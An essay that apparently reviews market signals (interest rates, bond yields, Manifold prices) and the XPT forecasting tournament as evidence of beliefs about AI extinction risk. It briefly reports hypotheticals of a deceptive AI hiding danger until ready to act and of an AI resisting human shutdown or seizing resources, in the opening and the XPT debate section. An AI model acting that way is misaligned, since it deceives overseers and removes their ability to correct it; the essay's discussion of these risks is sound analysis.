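Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) disputes the reply that catastrophe would come too suddenly for anyone to profit. It argues that if share prices won't fall even partly in advance, then no amount of further evidence will persuade investors, and people worried about AI are predicting that their own ideas will never spread. This is a good argument against those who expect evidence to build up gradually. If they think the danger is 50% and investors think it is close to zero, they should expect investors to move towards their view. But it doesn't answer those who think a deceptive AI would give no sign of danger until it was ready to act,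 because they expect the decisive evidence to arrive too late for a trade.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, at first thought this reply was wrong but changed his mind. He accepts that someone who can predict neither the path nor the date has almost nothing to bet on, though he adds that their belief is unfalsifiable. Even an investor who does expect warnings may run out of money before other people become afraid, because put options expire and have to be replaced. Another possible hedge, a fund that holds futures on market volatility, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. Krishnan suggests that someone with a few million dollars could ask a bank to design a product that pays out if AI causes a collapse, but it would be complicated and expensive.

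### What fear should do to interest rates

Thomas Kwa, commenting on Grilo's unemployment bet, declined to make a large bet himself because he thought financial markets would offer better odds on such unlikely events. His example was an option that pays if real interest rates become very high. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, explain why rates might rise. People have little reason to save if they expect to die soon or to be far richer soon. Either expectation leads people to lend less and borrow more, which raises real interest rates.

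The usual formula is

r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. The discount rate ρ combines ordinary impatience with the yearly chance of death. In an example from Chow and colleagues, ρ is 1% and σ is 1. When growth is 2% a year, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 30%, it would be 31%. Fear works through ρ instead. If growth stayed at 2% and people came to expect a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate would rise from 3% to about 8%.

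Real interest rates at the time were far below such levels. The US government's 30-year inflation-linked bonds yielded 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year bond at a real yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were "decisively rejecting" the view that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. Anyone who disagreed with these investors could profit by betting that rates would rise. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would lose about a quarter of its price if its yield rose from 1.6% to 2.6%.

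That conclusion is reasonable for explosive growth or near-certain extinction, but bond yields can't show whether investors see a smaller risk of extinction. If lenders think humanity has a probability s of surviving 30 years, they need an extra annual return of about s^(−1/30) − 1 to compensate for the risk.

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Addition to the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
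| 1% | 0.03 percentage points |
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 50% | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 8 percentage points |

The 30-year real yield rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% nine months later. That rise is more than four times what a 10% risk of extinction would add, so nobody could distinguish the effect of such a risk from those of inflation and central bank policy. The 1.6% yield is evidence against most investors privately expecting to die from AI, but not against them seeing a 10% chance of it.

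The formula also has better evidence for growth than for extinction risk. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Chow and colleagues warn that these periods overlap and that the four economies move together. The data also include no growth rates close to 30%. They found essentially no direct evidence on extinction risk, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the direction of the effect, but they don't show how much a whole society would cut its saving because of a danger most people doubt.

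Interest rates might also stay low even if people have great hopes for AI. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept one version of this objection. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments that nobody can buy today, extra money could be as valuable to people when they are richer as it is now, so they would keep saving. Uncertainty can also lower rates. If AI might make people either much richer or somewhat poorer, they may save more in case they end up poorer. Neither exception applies to extinction, because people would have no reason to save for a time after it.

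Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, reaches a more extreme prediction by assuming that wealthier households will control more of the AI that replaces human workers. People would then compete to be rich when it arrives, which raises one-year interest rates in the model to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition.

Rates had not risen in this way by spring 2026. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March, Halperin discussed why interest rates still didn't reflect Silicon Valley's expectations of growth.

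### Bond yields when new models come out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bond yields changed around news about AI. Their paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If new models made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, long-term yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

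Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this was luck by comparing the release dates with 5,000 random sets of dates from the same years. Within 15 trading days on either side of each release, changes as large as the real ones would arise by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Within 30 days, the figure was 13%, which economists would not normally treat as significant. A stricter test gave 8% for the shorter window and 15% for the longer one. They also checked how each release had affected Metaculus forecasts of when general AI would arrive, and found that yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

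Under the simplest model, these results mean that a typical release lowered either investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited plenty by 0.098 percentage points. It would be odd for evidence of faster AI progress to lower either one. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, took the result at face value in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), answering the title's question with "No". Andrews and Farboodi now draw nearly the opposite lesson, that investors may take transformative AI seriously, because AI releases seem to move the price of bonds not directly connected to AI.

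Other economists have tried to explain how yields could fall while hopes for AI rise. AI might enrich wealthy people who save most of what they earn, and their savings would push rates down. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* introduces work with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, who suggest that growth from AI would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer to hold. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell when companies released models they kept under their own control, but rose when they released models anyone could download.

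The size of the effect is a reason for caution. If 30 releases had each permanently lowered yields by 0.1 points, the total would be 3 points, nearly twice the entire 30-year real yield at the end of 2022. Either the effect fades or something else pushed yields up by a similar amount. But if any of the rival explanations is right, the original argument is also weakened, because interest rates could stay low even when investors had high hopes for AI, and low rates would no longer be evidence that they doubted it.

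### When a winning share pays nobody

Prediction markets let traders bet directly on extinction. Traders buy "yes" shares, which pay $1 if an event happens, or "no" shares, which pay $1 if it doesn't. When a "yes" share costs 14 cents, anyone who thinks the event is more than 14% likely can expect to profit by buying it, and anyone who thinks it is less likely can expect to profit by buying "no". The price therefore reflects what traders believe. This doesn't work for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a "yes" share. Someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely has no more reason to hold one to the end than someone who thinks it is impossible. If traders cared only about the final payout, the price would fall towards zero no matter how likely extinction was.

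On Manifold, whose play money is called mana, prices haven't fallen that low. Dillard's list of markets, *Manifold Creator*, showed in June 2026 that 814 traders had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 14%. One reason is that betting "no" earns very little. A trader who paid 86 mana for shares that return 100 mana in 2100 would earn about 0.2% a year. A LessWrong user called Scrooge McDuck makes the same point and concludes that such prices behave "more like opinion polls". A reader of a post by Kendiukhov, who has created several markets on AI doom, calls them "mana-weighted polls". Unlike in an ordinary poll, the people with the most mana have the most influence.

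A trader can still profit from a "yes" share by selling it before the catastrophe to someone more frightened. The price is therefore somewhat informative, but mainly as a forecast of what other traders will think.

The bias persists when the deadline is nearer. Manifold's question on whether humans will be extinct before 2030 resolves to "no" if anyone is alive on 1 January 2030. Betting on "no" ties up mana for less time than on a question with a later deadline, so traders have more reason to push the price towards zero, whether or not the danger is small.

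Manifold has tried to make long-running questions more attractive by lending traders back part of their stakes without interest. This mostly helps by leaving less of a trader's stake tied up until the question resolves. The loans give a trader who expects the world to end no special reason to buy "yes". That trader could spend the loan and never repay it, but they could do the same with a loan against a "no" share or a bet on any other distant event.

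The creator of Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed* planned another way to return the stakes. The question will first resolve as "N/A", which cancels the trades and gives everyone their mana back, and then resolve properly in 2060. One trader thought this was unnecessary because, by their calculation, two months of daily loans would leave only about 9% of the original stakes in the market. Another replied that Manifold now limits how much people can borrow. Resolving the question early frees the traders' mana but leaves them with little at stake for decades. Because the question assumes that humanity survives, its prices reflect only what traders think might contribute to survival, not how likely they think survival is.

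In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, traders predict how much risk experts in 2100 will think people should have assigned in 2023. Because the question assumes survival, winning bets can be paid out. But as one commenter pointed out, those experts will know that humanity survived. They will probably underestimate the danger as a result, and traders who foresee this have a reason to bet on a low number.

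The remaining option is a market on disasters that most people would survive. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* would pay if AI killed that many people within three months. Traders put the chance at 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that AI kills everyone in most futures where this happens, so the question concerns the narrow case in which it kills half a billion people and Manifold can still pay its customers.

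Scrooge McDuck would start with much smaller disasters and extrapolate. Wars and plagues become rarer in a fairly regular way as the death toll rises, and bets on smaller AI disasters might reveal a similar curve. The estimated chance of extinction would depend heavily on the curve's slope. Suppose traders put the chance that AI kills at least a million people at 1%. If the probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the death toll, the chance of eight billion deaths is about 0.01%. If it is inversely proportional to the fifth root, the chance is about 0.17%, roughly 15 times higher. Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, because an AI able to kill millions of people despite human resistance might have no reason to stop there. A curve fitted to smaller disasters would then badly underestimate the chance of extinction.

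## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its gap on AI

Bettors and traders can't collect on human extinction, so the most direct way to learn how likely people think it is is to ask them. The largest forecasting tournament on such risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. The two groups had four months to persuade each other, with cash prizes for good arguments, but few participants changed their minds.

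### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Philip Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, organised the XPT. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that he and Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey of such risks and found none. Many people relied on the philosopher Toby Ord's table of personal estimates in *The Precipice*. Other writers used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction, so the organisers spent about six months writing definitions. The XPT defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counts any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

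Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with FRI, swaps these two numbers. That must be a slip, because the post also lists 88 superforecasters who answered the questions about AI. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

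The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw what the other teams had concluded and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words.

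Every participant answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also got a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. FRI's funders worried that discussing engineered diseases might spread dangerous ideas, so FRI asked about those only in a survey afterwards.

Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash. FRI also set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accurate short-run forecasts under a proper scoring rule. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other forecasters will say. But FRI paid nothing for participants' own probabilities of extinction by 2100, and Karger says that its main results, including the 0.38% and the 3%, are these unpaid answers.

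### The forecasts

Hadshar reports the following medians for AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The well-known gap of nearly a factor of ten is for extinction by 2100, where the experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts' median is 37 times as high for 2050 and 200 times as high for 2030, although both groups thought extinction that soon was very unlikely. For 2030, the superforecasters' median is one in a million and the experts' is one in 5,000.

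Superforecasters and experts disagree mostly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, and less about whether it would then kill nearly everyone else. If each set of medians belonged to a single person, the typical superforecaster would give an AI catastrophe by 2100 an 18% chance of ending in extinction (0.38 / 2.13), and the typical expert would give it 25%. The experts' forecast of extinction is 7.9 times as high because they think a catastrophe is 5.6 times as likely and extinction after a catastrophe is 1.4 times as likely.

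The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, and put the chance of a nuclear one at 4%. But they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

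Relative to superforecasters, AI experts were about as alarmed as experts on nuclear war, who put the chance of nuclear extinction at about 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The ratio for AI was almost the same, but the gap in percentage points was larger, at 2.6 points instead of about half a point. The ratio matters more to someone weighing the cost of a safety measure against the expected number of lives saved, because a risk eight times as large justifies eight times the cost. Someone who wants to keep the total risk below some limit, such as 1%, would care more about the gap in points.

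The two groups did agree that the chance of extinction by 2100 from asteroids and other natural causes was around 0.004%. Karger infers that experts don't simply exaggerate every small risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the blogger Scott Alexander noticed that the groups gave similar answers where there were past cases to count, as with declarations of a health emergency, and disagreed about things that had never happened. That makes stupidity an unlikely explanation for the gap, but neither group could check its method on AI against past cases.

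Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war too. They might be gloomy, or they might believe that the world is fragile in ways that make every danger worse. They might also expect AI to help someone start a pandemic or a war. Karger thinks the data can't separate these explanations.

### Fast progress, different consequences

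Most public bets on AI have been about how fast it will advance, but the XPT's experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about that than about its danger. The median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. Experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. FRI also found that the groups' forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030 differed little or not at all.

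They disagreed far more about the economy. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%, about the same ratio as for extinction. Karger suspects that this disagreement about growth is an important part of the explanation, because people who expect society to adopt AI gradually, under regulation, have less reason to expect either explosive growth or a disaster. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, guessed that about half the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century.

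After the tournament, FRI surveyed the participants again and asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world just as profoundly. In another version, it asked them to assume that the economy had grown by more than 15% in a single year. The first row below shows the same people's forecasts from the tournament.

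| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, given explosive growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given explosive growth by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

Hadshar concludes that superforecasters more than quadruple their estimate when they assume AGI, but the wording of the question also changed. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, while the survey asked only for "the probability of human extinction". In the tournament, the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% and 6%, the same as their survey answers assuming AGI. So the assumption may have made no difference, and some participants may have been answering a broader question.

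For 2200, the experts' estimate is only about twice the superforecasters', although just 23 experts answered. Some superforecasters may have doubted that the danger would arrive before 2100 more than they doubted the danger itself.

### What the two sides argued

Much of the debate was about whether an AI could kill nearly everyone. One team wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand people belong to uncontacted tribes. A third thought an AI would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons. Another argument was that several nuclear-armed states would try to stop a hostile AI from taking over mines and chip factories.

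The worried side answered that an AI could kill people without hunting them down, by designing a pathogen, starting a nuclear war or attacking supply chains, and that it might have to succeed only once. It could also make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect, for example by cooling the planet to suit its machines. The argument about remote villages is good against an AI that kills people because they are rivals, but weak against one that remakes the planet. It also doesn't apply to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

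Participants also argued about why an AI would harm people. Sceptics said that it would bear no ill will and could look for resources in space instead. Their opponents thought it could be dangerous without ill will, because it might stop people from shutting it down or use up resources people need to live. They added that several AIs might fight each other, with humans caught in between.

Finally, the sides differed about how people would respond. Sceptics expected AI safety research to keep growing, with help from AI, and expected governments to regulate AI. They also thought people would refuse to hand over critical systems because the risk would be obvious. The worried side replied that safety research was already falling behind, and that AI control of such systems would be too efficient to resist. They added that if progress came suddenly, there might be only a few chances to correct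 a mistake. This part of the debate depends on judgments about institutions as much as on technical knowledge, which weakens the case for deferring to AI experts.

Sceptics also noted that AI enthusiasts had often predicted breakthroughs too early. Two members of one team wanted to give little weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom they considered overconfident and often wrong. His forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad was still open at the time, and it later turned out better than Paul Christiano's. Rapid progress since 2022 has weakened the sceptics' argument that AI might stall, but not their arguments about remote villages or regulation.

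### Four months of persuasion

In their first, private forecasts, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5% and AI experts put it at 6%. By the end of the tournament, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap had shrunk from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the ratio from 12 to 8.

All of that convergence came from the experts, since the superforecasters moved slightly further away. A superforecaster who started at 0.5% and gave the experts' 6% equal weight would have moved to about 3%, where the experts ended up. However, Karger doesn't read much into the change. It is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts were independent, and they weren't, because the forecasters had spent months arguing with each other and were reading the same news. With only about 30 AI experts, a few people near the middle could also move the median a long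 way.

FRI concluded that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. This seems right for the superforecasters but slightly overstated for the AI experts, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction halved.

Dropout makes persuasion harder to measure. Only 72 of the 89 superforecasters and 39 of the 80 experts finished all four stages, which means 19% and 51% dropped out. FRI kept the forecasts of people who left early, so its AI results include 88 superforecasters rather than just the 72 who finished. Those forecasts count in the medians, but nobody knows whether further debate would have changed them. Karger calls this a big problem for studying changes in belief, though he suspects that those who left wouldn't have changed their minds much.

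Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for the lack of movement. They write that it would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do this more freely when no result can come soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

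The second finding looks like bias. The first is weaker evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 has no reason to make unusual predictions for 2024. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the short-run questions had little connection with the long-run ones. The superforecasters changed their forecasts least, and their behavior needs explaining as much as that of the worried participants.

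People can also reasonably refuse to change their forecasts because they think the other side is less reliable. Superforecasters could point to their records and experts to their knowledge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

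Scott Alexander, who did not take part, lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction by AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% after reading the results. He joked that since the participants had refused to defer to each other, he had permission not to defer to them.

### Agreement on where to spend

Both groups still wanted to spend money on AI. Before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, how they would assign 100 new researchers, and how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything. AI got the largest share every time, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear war after the tournament.

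This is consistent with their forecasts. A 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, far more than their forecasts imply for extinction from any other single cause. If they also thought that other risks already had more money, it would make sense to spend the next dollar on AI risk. But the questions fixed the budget, so the answers don't show that superforecasters wanted to spend more on preventing disasters overall. The money was also imaginary, so allocating it to AI risk cost them nothing.

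### What taking part signals

A bet costs more to someone who is only pretending to believe in it, but joining the XPT took the same work whatever number a participant entered. Karger describes participation as taking about 50 hours, and one participant remembered spending 90 minutes on a single question about pandemics. That much effort suggests that people cared about the subject, but under Spence's condition it is not evidence that they believed their own forecasts. They also earned no more for an honest answer about 2100 than for a dishonest one.

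The better reason to believe them is that they had little to gain by pretending. FRI's main results are medians, which draw no attention to any individual, and one participant recalled that most teammates were anonymous usernames. A median is also hard to manipulate. An expert who believed 10% could not have raised it by claiming 90%, because both numbers are above the median. One who believed 1% could have claimed 10%, but with 29 forecasts that would only have moved the median to the next higher forecast.

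Experts had a professional interest in the dangers they study, which could have influenced their views without making them dishonest. Some superforecasters were attached to a reputation for not falling for hype. People influenced by either interest would still be reporting what they believed in a tournament or a bet.

### Who took part

Even if every participant was honest, the medians reflect only the views of people who chose to join. FRI contacted academic laboratories, companies and think tanks, and asked its professional networks to share the invitation. About 500 people applied. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample and accepts that they were probably younger than most people would expect.

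About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement who quotes the full report. The effective altruism movement has worried about AI for longer than most people have, so this probably raised the experts' median. It is hard to tell by how much, because some experts may have attended only after their own research made them worried.

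Selection may also have worked the other way, making the gap between the groups look smaller than it is. Karger points out that the most frightened experts might have been too busy trying to prevent a disaster to spend months on the tournament. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong. If many others declined for the same reason, the superforecasters who did join were more worried than superforecasters in general.

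Another reader suggested that joining was a much stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who was already used to entering tournaments. The experts who joined might therefore be unusually open to unconventional ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader proposed testing this by recruiting academics from unrelated fields, who would be just as busy. That would be a better comparison than a quick poll of the public.

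Some participants may also have been mislabeled as experts or superforecasters. McCluskey, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, met only a fraction of the participants but noticed none with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts. Two other people later wrote that FRI had accepted them although they were neither experts nor superforecasters, and one believed FRI had counted them as a superforecaster. A few such mistakes would hardly affect a median of 88 forecasts, but they could matter more among 30 experts.

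### How good was the debate?

Several participants were disappointed. One estimated that only about a third of their team joined the discussion at all. Another saw forecasters give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A third, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. A fourth doubted that written comments suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

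McCluskey blamed the number of questions. The organisers asked everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 and encouraged them to look at more, so few people had time to find out exactly why they disagreed about AI. He remembered one clear success, with someone who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed them to Judea Pearl's mathematical theory of causation, the person came to see the problem as potentially solvable. But he suspected that the person had other objections that the two of them never discussed.

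Karger followed the discussions as they happened and agrees that their quality varied a lot. Some were excellent, and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite Toby Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that these were just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would get no further.

His defence is that critics can always say participants should have spent more time, and that no earlier study of these risks had got as much effort out of experts and superforecasters. That is a fair defence of the tournament as a survey, but a less convincing one of the claim that persuasion fails, because a shallow debate is a poor test of whether a deeper one would change people's minds. FRI evidently saw the problem, since it later brought together a smaller group to discuss only AI.

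Participants may also have copied numbers that FRI showed them. For AI, the background material listed seven earlier estimates and surveys, four of which gave 5%. The experts' first median was close to that, at 6%. The superforecasters saw the same list and answered 0.5%, so the list can't explain the gap by itself. It could even have lowered some forecasts. One participant who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22% thought that others had treated Ord's 10% as the most extreme view they could respectably hold.

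### The Unjournal's evaluations

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, published two evaluations of FRI's report in 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on 29 July and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* on 1 August. It later asked Claude to compare the report with the 2025 journal version. That comparison, *Deep Analysis*, lists the evaluators' criticisms. The evaluators questioned how FRI had defined expertise, whether the earlier estimates had influenced participants, and whether dropout had biased the results. They also criticised the lack of training and the statistical methods, including confidence intervals that did not properly capture the uncertainty.

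The last criticism is important but easy to overlook. The superforecasters' 95% interval covers only the uncertainty about what the median superforecaster would say. If every superforecaster had copied the same wrong number, the interval would have had no width. For total extinction risk by 2100, the upper end of the interval is only about twice the lower end, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the superforecasters knew the risk to within a factor of two.

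Karger and colleagues gave The Unjournal no written reply. According to *Deep Analysis*, however, the journal version discusses one weakness at length. The Delphi method, an older way of combining expert judgments, keeps participants anonymous throughout so they can change their minds without embarrassment. The XPT guaranteed anonymity only in the first stage, and Karger and colleagues concede in the journal version that this "may have been a mistake". The Unjournal doesn't know whether its evaluators prompted this discussion, since the journal's own reviewers could also have asked for it.

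### Two per cent or one in 30 million

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited online. Their initial median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 2% from AI and 5% from any cause. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger wondered whether the tournament had taught him anything that a quick poll could not have.

FRI then asked the public again, but this time people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", after seeing eight or ten examples of unlikely events with their true probabilities. The median for extinction from AI fell to one in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than in the first survey. The median for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

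Because FRI changed two things at once, it is unclear how much of the fall came from the odds and how much from the examples. People answering in percentages tend to choose whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. The examples may have lowered the answers just as artificially. When FRI removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant "extremely unlikely" and chosen whichever listed number expressed that.

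Fluent people can have the same trouble. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing human extinction, but suggested about 15% when asked for a number.

The XPT would have a serious problem if its participants were as easy to sway. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, replying to readers of the institute's announcement, thought the participants were harder to sway because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. One reader answered that a much smaller effect would still be enormous. If different wording lowered the experts' estimate by a factor of 1,000, it would fall from 3% to about one in 33,000.

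The superforecasters gave a probability of one in a million for 2030, so they were willing to use very small numbers. They probably didn't choose 0.38% just because they had no lower option. The experts' figures for 2030 are also small, though many of the probabilities they had seen before the tournament were round percentages. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, FRI had not yet tried the second set of questions on either group.

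## How the tournament scored forecasts nobody can check

Organisers have no useful way to pay people for honest forecasts of human extinction by 2100, so FRI paid XPT participants to predict each other's forecasts. This method, called reciprocal scoring, lets organisers pick winners within days. It can't show whose estimate of extinction risk is right, but FRI found that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates.

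### What a prize in 2100 does to a forecast

At 5% interest, a promise in 2022 to pay $100 in 2100 is worth about $2, and most participants would be dead before they could collect. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honest forecasts when payment is unlikely, as long as the chance of payment is the same whatever happens. But the expected payment is too small to justify an afternoon's research.

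Extinction is a worse problem than delay because it cancels the payment in one outcome only. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of extinction is p and reports q, and the organisers will pay $100 minus $100 times the Brier score. Nobody collects if humanity dies out, so the expected payment is

(1 − p) × $100 × (1 − q²)

which is highest when q is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone who believes 10% gives up 90 cents by saying so, and someone who believes 50% gives up $12.50. Lehmann compares this to asking an adviser for the chance that a firm will go bankrupt before it pays the adviser's fee.

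The scoring method is unlikely to have pushed the superforecasters' numbers down, because most of the XPT's prize money was for other things, though some readers of Astral Codex Ten suspected that it had.

### Predicting the other team

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed a way to reward people sooner. Organisers choose forecasters with good records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each person researches the question, discusses it with teammates and submits a number. The organisers then pay each person according to how close that number is to the other team's median, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance.

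Suppose Dana competes against Ed, Fay and Gus, who put the chance of some disaster by 2100 at 1%, 2% and 9%. Their median is 2%. If Dana submits 5%, her penalty is (0.05 − 0.02)² = 0.0009, and if she submits 3%, it is 0.0001. Gus could raise his answer to 90% without changing her penalty. If Dana believes the chance is 5% but correctly expects a median of 2%, she does best by submitting 2%.

The XPT avoided this conflict by asking for two kinds of number. According to Hadshar, participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the predictions counted towards their reciprocal scores. An expert whose own probability was 20% could report it and still win by predicting that the superforecasters would say 0.4%. This removed the reason to misreport, but participants got no reward for their own probabilities, just as they wouldn't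 in an ordinary survey.

In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues call this pairing of questions "shadowing". They describe scores based on real events as the gold standard and scores based on other people's opinions as silver. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) doesn't keep to that distinction and treats the XPT's forecasts as "the gold standard" for estimating the risk of biological catastrophes.

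### When honesty is the best reply

Karger and Monrad's paper illustrates the main weakness of reciprocal scoring with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero without doing any work, find a figure of 100 million with a quick search, or arrive at 500 million through serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three agree. If Bob and Charlie both say zero, Anna would lose the prize by giving a better answer. Each forecaster does best by matching the other two, whichever figure they choose, so the group could settle on any of the three. The organisers couldn't tell that the agreed figure was wrong, because they don't know the right one.

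The careful answer becomes the only stable one if Anna always does the work, the others know that someone like her is taking part, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone believes that all who work hard will reach the same answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the idea using a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If forecasters all expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

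The assumption that hard work leads to the same answer is the weak one for AI. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate of the truth is t and they expect other people's answers to average m. If they give weight α to being right and weight π to the prize, their best report is

f = (αt + πm) / (α + π)

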